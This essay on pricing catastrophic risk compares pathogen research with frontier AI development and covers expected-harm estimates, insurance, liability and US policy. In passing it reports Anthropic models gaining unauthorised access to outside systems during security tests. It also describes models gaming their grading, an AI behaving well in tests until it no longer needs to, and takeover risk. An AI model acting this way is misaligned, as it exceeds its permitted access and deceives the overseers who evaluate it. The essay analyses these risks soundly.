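Physicists are used to dismissing ideas that have a 1% chance of being right, which saves time in ordinary research. But *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* argues that even a 1 in a million chance of error is "far from negligible" when the whole world is at stake. It recommends appointing a second team to look for flaws in the safety case, as do Ord and colleagues. A second team would cost very little compared with building a collider.

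### Virus research and two estimates that differ by a factor of millions

H5N1 bird flu often kills the people it infects, but it rarely spreads from person to person. In 2012 research groups reported making strains that could spread through the air between mammals. Supporters said the work would help scientists watch for dangerous strains and design vaccines. Opponents feared that an accident or deliberate misuse could start a pandemic. In January 2012 influenza researchers agreed to pause the work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year (*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In 2014 the US government stopped funding such experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses while it studied the risks.

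Virologists have an advantage over collider physicists because laboratories keep some record of their accidents. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) used American records from 2004 to 2010. Staff in high-containment laboratories had caught four infections at work in 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory operating for one year), a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Published models suggested that if someone caught a highly transmissible flu virus, it would have a 5% to 60% chance of spreading widely. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

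They estimated between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. The lower figure is for a 0.01% chance of a pandemic that kills 20 million people, and the higher one is for a 0.1% chance of one that kills 1.4 billion. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) argued in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* that even a moderate research programme would put many lives at risk. If each laboratory had a 0.2% chance of an infection each year, ten laboratories working for ten years would have an 18% chance of at least one.

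By contrast, Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the 2012 experiments in Rotterdam, estimated in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that such research would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents that count | All recorded infections in American high-containment laboratories | Infections with viruses, of which the records showed none |
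| Safeguards | Those of an average laboratory in the records | Those of his own laboratory |
| Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Less than 1 in 33 billion |

The lack of viral infections matters less than it seems to. Having no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate of up to 3/2,044, or 0.15%, by the same rule used earlier for a dam with no recorded failures. That is not far below the original 0.2%. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) made this point in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, adding that accidental infections had occurred in or from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan, and that laboratories everywhere tend to underreport such accidents.

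Most of the gap must therefore come from how much protection Fouchier thought his safeguards gave. His staff were experienced and vaccinated against H5N1. They worked in pairs when handling animals, did their experiments inside closed cabinets, and wore masks and protective suits. He was right that an average over many American laboratories is a poor guide to a specially built laboratory with precautions like these.

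But multiplying the effects of safeguards can make a risk look much smaller than it is. If six safeguards each reduce the risk tenfold, and they fail independently, together they reduce it by a factor of a million. If one accident in a thousand defeats all six at once, they reduce it only by a factor of about a thousand. For instance, a worker who does not realise that she is infected has no reason to isolate herself. At Fukushima, a single wave flooded most of the emergency generators meant to back one another up.

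The formula for flawed arguments is more convincing here than it was for colliders, where the chance of disaster if the safety argument failed was a guess about unknown physics. For viruses, we can base that chance on past accidents and on pandemics that have killed millions of people. Suppose we are 99.9% sure that Fouchier is right, and think that otherwise the risk is at the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10 million per laboratory-year, over 3,000 times his figure. If a pandemic would kill 20 million people, that is two expected deaths a year for each laboratory.

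The US government commissioned a third assessment from a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, which finished it in 2016. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) reports that Gryphon put numbers on the risk of accidents and on some of the risk of misuse, but described the benefits only in words. Gryphon mostly compared modified strains with natural ones. Such a comparison can show that one experiment is ten times as dangerous as another without showing whether the danger is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 33 billion.

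Gryphon concluded that the risk of misuse looked at least as large as the risk of accidents. The estimates by Lipsitch and Inglesby and by Fouchier covered only accidents, so on this view the total risk would be at least twice either estimate.

### Adding the risk to the price of a grant

Gryphon's difficulty with benefits is general, because researchers can't list the discoveries an experiment might lead to the way they can list the steps by which a virus might escape. Farquhar and colleagues therefore propose that funders stop trying to compare risks directly with benefits. Someone else would estimate an experiment's expected harm in money and add it to the cost of the grant. A $1 million project with $2 million of expected harm would compete as a $3 million project. Scientists would still decide which projects were worth their full cost.

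At present, the public bears most of that harm. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Pirbright, in southern England, where a government-funded institute and a private vaccine company shared a site. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, which affects livestock, escaped through badly maintained drains. Nobody could show that a particular party had been negligent, so the site's occupants didn't have to pay damages. The government paid for the compulsory slaughter of animals, farmers lost business, and shoppers paid more for food. If the occupants had faced a yearly charge that fell when they repaired the drains, they would have had a better reason to repair them.

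One way to set the price is to make laboratories buy liability insurance and hold them liable for accidents even when no one can prove negligence. Many universities now insure themselves, and a large enough accident would leave them unable to pay the damages, like the small oil drillers in Texas. Insurers would have a financial reason to estimate the risk accurately, because one that charged too little would attract customers and then lose money on them, a danger experienced insurers know to watch for.

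The alternative is for the state to commission an estimate of the risk and charge laboratories accordingly. This would also work for misuse. If terrorists used a published paper to make a weapon, a court would struggle to decide how much blame belonged to the scientists who wrote it, but a state could charge for that risk in advance.

Either way, someone has to choose between the competing estimates. The table shows the yearly charge for one laboratory, assuming a pandemic that kills 20 million people and a value of $9 million for each expected death.

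| Estimate | Chance of a pandemic per year | Expected deaths | Yearly charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest by Lipsitch and Inglesby | 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | $18 billion |
| 99.9% confidence in Fouchier | 1 in 10 million | 2 | $18 million |
| Fouchier | 1 in 33 billion | 0.0006 | About $5,500 |

The first charge would end the research, while the last would barely affect a laboratory's budget. The $9 million figure comes from American choices. A lower value for deaths in poorer countries would reduce all three charges, but the ratios between them would remain just as large. Pricing would at least make funders and scientists state their estimates openly, which Farquhar and colleagues consider an advantage.

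Insurance also has a problem with the largest disasters. No insurer could pay for a global pandemic, so Farquhar and colleagues expect that the law would have to cap liability, as it does for American nuclear plants. With a $10 billion cap and a 1 in 10,000 risk, an insurer would charge about $1 million a year, although the expected harm was $18 billion. Insurance would give laboratories a good reason to prevent another Pirbright, but premiums would leave out almost all the cost of a pandemic. A price set by the state would not need a cap, although politicians and universities might press the state to set it too low.

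Laboratories might also hide accidents and near misses if reporting them raised their premiums. Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding insurers to raise premiums after a report, much as American aviation usually does not penalize pilots who report their own errors. That would remove this reason to hide accidents, but it would stop insurers from using some of the best evidence about which laboratories are careless.

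Charging in only one country might drive research to places with weaker rules. Farquhar and colleagues think many scientists would stay at leading laboratories anyway, and that journals could require proof of insurance before publishing certain papers. Universities would also face a new bill, but they suggest governments could raise research budgets to match, because the public already pays this cost unpredictably, after a disaster.

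### American policy since May 2025

The United States has prohibited some of this research instead of pricing it. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a germ or toxin new properties that make it more harmful. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, announced in *Implementation Update* (2025) that it would terminate or suspend such projects. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), published in the Chinese journal 科技导报, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 were still on hold in September 2026, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

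The lasting rules came in July 2026 with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It bans federal funding for research that is likely enough to produce any of seven outcomes, such as making an organism more transmissible or more resistant to treatment, if the result could seriously harm society. It covers all disease-causing organisms, not just a list of known threats. It also bans funding for mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. If a project only might produce one of the seven outcomes, a new independent body must review it before an agency can fund it.

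The ban is not fully in operation. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the government planned to start in mid-November, but no agency appears to have issued its guidance by early December. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review body are in place. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes the coming reviews as independent and "top-down".

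Scientists on both sides of the debate over the research have criticised the policy. 科技导报 quotes Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, as saying that the policy could be too lax or too strict, because it is so uncertain how officials will apply it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks it will discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should spend on safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that some supporters of tighter regulation also fear the vague wording will make the rules less clear.

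The policy counts research as having the potential for a dangerous outcome only if experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". It explicitly excludes experiments where the outcome is possible but "highly unlikely". Some cut-off is necessary, or every experiment on a germ would need a review, but this one ignores the size of the harm. Suppose an experiment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a strain that would kill 20 million people if it escaped, and the strain would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping. Experts might reasonably call producing the strain highly unlikely and exempt the experiment, even though the expected loss is 20 deaths.

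Scientists also remain the first judges of their own work. Each lead researcher must state in writing whether a proposal falls under the rules. A researcher who answers yes must prepare a risk assessment with a committee at their institution and then wait for the outside review, which should take no more than 90 days. A researcher who answers no avoids both steps, although the review body may audit up to a quarter of such answers each year. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, which gives researchers a strong reason not to lie. But a sincere researcher who wants to do the experiment may still be too ready to believe it is safe.

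NIH is also rewriting its general laboratory safety rules. The draft in *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend them from genetically engineered material to all biological hazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk work. Comments closed on 19 October.

Both sets of rules rely mainly on the government's power to withhold money. Institutions that take federal funds for the life sciences must also report dangerous work they fund from other sources, but a company with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight. The government says it would need new legislation to stop dangerous research by everyone.

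## Companies building frontier AI

The American ban on dangerous biological research works mainly by withholding public money, so it has little effect on companies that don't rely on that money. Companies building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, get their money from investors and customers. They have also been far more open about danger than TEPCO, which did not tell the public about its 15.7-metre tsunami calculation before the disaster. The heads of several AI companies have said publicly that their technology might lead to human extinction.

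Developers who say frontier AI could cause severe harm and keep building it can't claim they didn't know about the danger. They may be giving it too little weight or leaving other people to bear most of it, or they may think the world would be less safe if they stopped.

### A warning to shareholders

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company feared that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An existential risk threatens human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Anthropic also called its safeguards "incomplete".

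Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic admitted its models may improve faster than its safety measures. The company disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests, though it found no evidence that they were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning to investors that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophe.

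Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, objects that Anthropic counted these harms only as costs to its shareholders. He points out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) that the filing lists even the company's candour as a financial risk, because the company's public statements about AI "may be used against us in litigation". He wants Anthropic to also publish a "Public Risk Statement" about the risks to everyone else.

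Every company that sells shares to the public must list in its prospectus what investors could lose, and none has to add up the harm to other people. Anthropic's omission of that total therefore doesn't show that it ignores the harm. But Chakravorti is right that investors get a 90-page warning and the public gets nothing comparable, although Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against the public's. His model for a public statement is a register of 103 AI risks drawn from investigations, court cases and press reports. A statement built that way would be poor at anticipating a catastrophe that hasn't happened before, although it would record past harms well.

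A prospectus is also weak evidence of what a company believes. Lawyers have a reason to list every conceivable danger, because investors can sue over any the company leaves out, while executives have a reason to make the company sound like a normal business. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic tried to sound normal by playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

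Statements by staff are more revealing. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (Semafor, *How do you price the end of the world?*, 2026). The State of AI reports that Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic and leads research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, agreed with the researcher. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any person. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a figure of 10% to 25%, although he seems to have meant a civilisation-scale catastrophe, which need not kill everyone.

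### A $1 trillion company and a $20 trillion harm

Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion and has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $20 trillion of harm. For comparison, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, by an estimate quoted in Weil (2026), *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The expected loss to society is $20 billion a year. The shareholders can lose only the $1 trillion their company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $1 billion a year. It may be less, because victims might not be able to prove which company's model hurt them.

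Like the Texas drillers, the shareholders would be better off without many precautions whose benefits to society exceed their cost, even if they agreed with everything in the prospectus.

These companies have a much stronger reason to prevent smaller harms. A 10% chance of causing $200 billion of harm has the same expected loss of $20 billion, but a company worth $1 trillion could pay the full $200 billion. Ordinary lawsuits are smaller still. A Florida jury awarded victims of a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot more than $240 million, according to EconoFact. A $1 trillion company is judgment-proof only for the rarest and worst outcomes, whereas many of the Texas drillers could not pay to plug their wells.

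The size of liability that would bankrupt a company also changes quickly. Using figures from mid-2025, Trout thought a sudden $20 billion liability could bankrupt many AI start-ups, though possibly not Anthropic. By October 2026, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's count.

### A catastrophe that would also kill the developers

TEPCO's shareholders could leave other people to bear most of the harm from a nuclear accident. Human extinction would kill AI developers too, so they might seem to already have every reason to avoid it.

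But almost all of the loss would still be an externality. Suppose a developer with 5,000 employees has a 0.1% chance of causing the extinction of eight billion people. The expected loss is eight million deaths, including five among its own staff. At $9 million per expected death, the staff's share is $45 million and the total is $72 trillion. A company that cared only about its own people would not spend $50 million to remove the danger.

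The physicists who built particle colliders were in the same position, but the chance of disaster was at most 1 in 50 million, so they could sensibly ignore the risk to themselves. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate can't sensibly do that, because avoiding a 10% chance of death is worth about $900,000 at the same price, even to a person who cares about nobody else.

Competition removes most of that selfish reason to stop. Suppose a researcher thinks the chance of extinction is 10% if her company continues and would still be 9.5% if it closed, because rivals would continue. Closing the company would improve her own chance of survival by half a percentage point, which is worth $45,000 to her, and she may own shares worth far more. For humanity as a whole, closing it would prevent 40 million expected deaths.

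### Why Anthropic gave up pausing alone

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone while competitors kept going. The company believes that pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace and make it harder for careful ones to do safety research on the best models.

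That could be true. In the example above, the risk might rise to 11% if the company that closed was the most careful in the industry. But every developer can make this argument about itself, and they can't all be more careful than their rivals. The argument is also convenient for developers to believe, as it was convenient for NASA's managers to believe that eroded seals were safe.

Critics doubt that Anthropic is only keeping up with its rivals. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November 2026 called it "not a safe AI company", partly because the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. Mowshowitz also finds a plan to build self-improving AI first in the prospectus, and a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. He adds that the company is willing to let outside evaluators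 work inside it but wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry.

A company that says it would pause developing frontier AI only if its competitors did too should support a law requiring all of them to pause. How it lobbies on such a law is therefore a better test of its sincerity than whether it pauses alone.

Trout concludes that competition distorts developers' decisions at least as much as their limited ability to pay. He doubts that the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident. Competition does encourage some safety work, such as stopping chatbots from inventing facts, because that problem annoys customers and fixing it wins business. But developers don't gain customers by preventing a catastrophe that probably would not have happened anyway. Trout's evidence that they neglect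 preventing catastrophes includes reports of hurried tests for dangerous abilities and OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling superhuman AI.

Delays can also cost money directly. Anthropic told investors that it might delay or cancel the release of a model that needed more testing, and that this could hurt its competitive position (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

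Altruism would not fully solve the problem. Suppose five developers care only about humanity, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 41%, and the others' caution would not protect anyone from that release. Trout calls this the unilateralist's curse.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

All these calculations depend on a probability that nobody can look up. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI with human feedback, said in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so they learn to game the grading.

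Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, have been much less worried. In a 2022 tournament described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023), the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. In a later project, sceptical and worried forecasters spent weeks discussing each other's arguments, but their median estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 were still 0.12% and 20% respectively. Unfamiliarity with the other side's arguments therefore does not fully explain the disagreement.

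Superforecasters have since badly underestimated AI's progress. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of more recent forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off. Experts were closer but also expected slower progress than occurred.

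This is a good reason to distrust their dates, but a weaker reason to distrust their estimates of the risk of extinction. For AI to cause extinction, it must become capable enough, it must turn against people or help someone who wants to kill them, and every attempt to stop it must fail. A forecaster who is wrong about the first step could still be right about the others.

The two sides also disagree about how fast AI will advance. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median expert expected this by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. If they are right, developers and governments have two decades to learn from smaller accidents, but on Christiano's timetable they have hardly any time.

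Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) defend a middle position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They propose making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence.

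Their argument makes a sudden takeover seem less likely, but it applies less well to misuse, because a criminal who uses AI to make a weapon does not have to wait for institutions to adapt. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% risk amounts to about 30 million expected deaths. Someone who accepts that estimate can consistently think both that Christiano is far too pessimistic and that developers are taking far too little care.

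### 2% or 1 in 30 million

The public's estimates of extinction risk are even less stable than the experts'. When Karger and colleagues asked American college graduates for a percentage, the median answer was a 2% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. When they asked for odds of "1 in" some number and gave examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, the median fell to 1 in 30 million.

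The first answer implies 160 million expected deaths, and the second implies about 270 deaths. A real change of opinion about AI could not explain a gap that large. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 1% or 2% because those are the smallest whole percentages above zero. Examples of rare events remind people how small a probability can be, but may also push them towards the numbers in the examples. Most people have probably never formed a belief about the probability of extinction, so neither format reveals a true one.

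Wording affects researchers' answers too, though far less. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median researcher put the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 5%. Others were asked about the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%, even though the first outcome includes the second and so must be at least as likely.

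So polls are poor evidence that the public overestimates or neglects the danger of extinction, whether the chance they report is 2% or 1 in 30 million. People's policy preferences may be steadier than their estimates of the risk. Trout notes that about 70% of the researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey wanted more priority for safety research, and that this share hardly changed with the examples the survey gave.

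### How much risk is worth taking

AI could also make people much richer, so the right amount of risk may not be zero. The economist Charles Jones (2024) modelled the choice in *The A.I. Dilemma*. In his simplest example, AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% risk of human extinction. Society uses AI for *T* years and then stops, keeping the income it has gained. It picks the *T* that maximises

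e^(−0.01*T*) × *u*(e^(0.1*T*))

The first factor is the chance of surviving. The second is the value of a year of life at the new income, where today's income is 1.

Jones sets the value of life, *u*, at 6 for today's income, to match what people pay to avoid risks of death. Assuming each doubling of income adds the same amount to *u*, it reaches 6 + 0.1*T* after *T* years. One more year of AI adds 0.1 to *u* but carries a 1% chance of losing all of it. The gain equals the expected loss when 0.1 = 0.01 × (6 + 0.1*T*), which gives *T* = 40. By then people would be 55 times as rich if they survived, but the chance that they had died out would be 33%.

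The answer changes completely if the value of extra money falls faster as wealth grows. Economists measure how fast it falls with a number, γ, which is 1 in the case above.

| γ | Years of using AI | Growth in income | Risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3-fold | 2% |

When γ is 2 or 3, any increase in income, however large, makes life only slightly better, so people should accept little risk of extinction to become richer. Longer life can justify a much larger risk. Suppose people have a 1% chance of dying each year and discount the future by another 1% a year. If AI halved their death rate, the value of their remaining lives would rise by a third, and they should accept up to a 25% risk of extinction. They would be risking years of life to gain years of life, so the declining value of money hardly matters.

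Jones leaves future generations out of these calculations, and including them would make the estimated harm from extinction much larger. He also assumes that everyone shares the gains and the risk equally. AI companies' shareholders get a far larger share of the gains than of the risk, so if they still value more money, they will want to continue for longer than the rest of society should.

In a second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones calculates that if preventing one expected death is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than an average American produces in a year. He compares this with COVID-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its annual output to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He concludes that spending at least 1% of output a year on reducing AI risk, or about $300 billion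 in the United States, could be justified even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. The right amount is much smaller if nobody knows how to spend the money in ways that reduce the risk.

### What insurers can and can't cover

Compulsory insurance made Texas oil drillers more careful, but insurers are limiting their cover for AI companies. American state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from their policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026). EconoFact reports that the largest AI companies can't buy as much cover as they want. Trout notes that ordinary policies almost always exclude radiological harm, critical infrastructure failures and attacks resembling war, which include many of the catastrophes experts fear from AI.

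Even willing insurers could not cover the worst cases. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage. All US property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, less than 6% of a $20 trillion loss.

A $20 billion policy would barely change the incentives of the company in the example. Victims could collect at most $1.02 trillion instead of $1 trillion, and the company's expected yearly cost would rise from $1 billion to about $1.02 billion. Trout's case for compulsory insurance therefore rests on what insurers do before an accident. An insurer that stands to lose $2 billion will inspect its client and refuse cover if it finds bad practices, and it has no stake in winning the AI race.

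He compares two possible laws. One would make many companies insure against many kinds of harm, up to perhaps $100 million. He expects this to achieve little, because insurers would compete on price and wait to see what went wrong, and the largest developers would insure themselves through captives, insurance companies they own. He prefers a law that would apply only to the few leading developers and to named catastrophes, require at least $2 billion of cover, and ban captives.

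The premium itself would not deter companies much, and the conditions on the cover would matter much more. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the cover. At 10%, a $500 million policy would cost $50 million a year, and Anthropic took in nearly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, which could gain from such a law, although he says it did not fund his research. Insurers have also made things worse before. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* notes that before 2008 some insurers guaranteed complex mortgage securities they did not understand, which made the securities look safer and helped banks sell them.

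### Making rivals pay for one another

Trout expects that insurers would refuse to sell cover much above $500 million, and thinks governments should then push the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, cites a precedent, the fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752. The mutual spread knowledge of fire prevention and encouraged people to build with brick. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes that an AI mutual should enforce standards, review incidents and pay for shared safety research.

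A mutual insurer owned by AI developers could spread the cost of safety research among them. At present, a developer that pays for this research gives much of the benefit to its rivals, who can copy the results. The insurer's members would also know more about the technology than any outside insurer or regulator.

If a mutual insured the whole industry, the AI companies that owned it could agree to keep safety standards low. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so low standards across the industry could reduce the mutual's claims. Trout thinks strict liability would remove this temptation, because meeting the industry's standards would be no defence. A mutual also could not pay for the largest disasters, because it would have only its owners' assets.

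Under *shared residual liability*, if one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay, the others would have to pay part of the remainder, somewhat as American nuclear plants do. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this would put more money behind each developer's promises and give rivals a reason to cooperate. With five developers like the one in the example, each worth $1 trillion, victims could collect up to $5 trillion instead of $1 trillion. A developer would have no more reason to prevent its own catastrophe, which would ruin it anyway. But it would also expect to lose up to $4 billion a year from its rivals' catastrophes, so it would have a strong reason to watch them and to support rules that bind every developer.

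### Damages for a near miss

Weil, a law professor, supports compulsory insurance but expects it to do little about the most extreme risks. An insurer that a catastrophe would bankrupt has no reason to charge for losses it could never pay. He argues that insurance would still help indirectly, because the measures that prevent moderate harms, such as better security and closer monitoring of AI agents, also make catastrophes less likely. That is plausible for an AI that escapes from a badly secured test, but less so for one that behaves well in every test until it is powerful enough that it no longer needs to.

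His more direct proposal for the extreme risks is to make developers pay punitive damages for near misses. Suppose the company in the example has a 10% chance each year of an incident that has a 1% chance of becoming the $20 trillion catastrophe. If a court charged $200 billion for each incident, the company would expect to pay $20 billion a year, which equals the expected loss to society. It could also afford to pay, since the world and the company would still exist.

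The charge depends on the 1% estimate. If a court instead put the chance at 1 in 10,000, the charge would fall from $200 billion to $2 billion, and no expert could say with confidence which estimate was correct. A developer facing a $200 billion charge would also have a very strong reason to hide the incident. American aviation regulators learn about near misses by generally not punishing pilots who report them. Weil's approach would charge developers for near misses, so it would need investigators who could discover them without the company's help.

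### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Insurers object that they have no record of AI catastrophes to work from. They had no such record of large terrorist attacks in 2001 either. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes how the American government has since made insurers consider such attacks. Each year the Treasury writes a detailed account of an imaginary attack, and all but the smallest terrorism insurers must estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia, while others attack a large cloud computing provider with malicious software. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion.

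Carpenter and colleagues want the government to do the same for AI. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Regular exercises would build expertise, and might show that some frightening scenarios would cost less than people think. They concede that an AI catastrophe could be global and trigger others, making it much harder to price than a bomb in one city.

The exercise would be a good remedy for consequence neglect, the habit of never asking how bad an unlikely event would be. It would do less to improve estimates of probability, since the Treasury asks insurers what an attack would cost, not how likely it is. In the example, insurers might arrive at the $20 trillion loss but would know no more about the 0.1% probability. The exercise also wouldn't make anyone pay more for taking the risk.

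Other proposals would put a price on the risk. Trout (2024) suggests that the government should insure developers against disasters too large for private insurers, and charge them according to the risk. He points out that governments would be judgment-proof too if the catastrophe were existential. The charge could still work as a tax, because developers would pay for the risk every year even if no one could ever collect on the policy. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. A developer with worse safety practices would pay more interest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists such bonds, a developers' mutual and government support among the tools that extreme AI risks may require.

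Under each of these schemes, someone has to choose a probability, the same problem a government would have in pricing virus research. If the yearly chance of the $20 trillion catastrophe is 0.1%, a fair yearly charge is $20 billion. At 1%, about what Hubinger's figure for extinction implies, the charge is $200 billion. If the chance is closer to the superforecasters' figure, the charge is about $1 billion.

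### Liability in the draft SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would make developers legally liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). This could help victims who can show that an AI hurt them but not that its developer was negligent. It would also give the company in the example a stronger reason to prevent harms of up to $1 trillion. It would add no incentive above that amount, and no court would exist to enforce it after an extinction.

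Other parts of the draft would apply before any harm occurred, placing government evaluators inside AI companies and letting the government require limits on how fast AI's abilities grow. A limit that applied to every developer would also address Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, at least within the United States. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, half of the three years in Christiano's warning.
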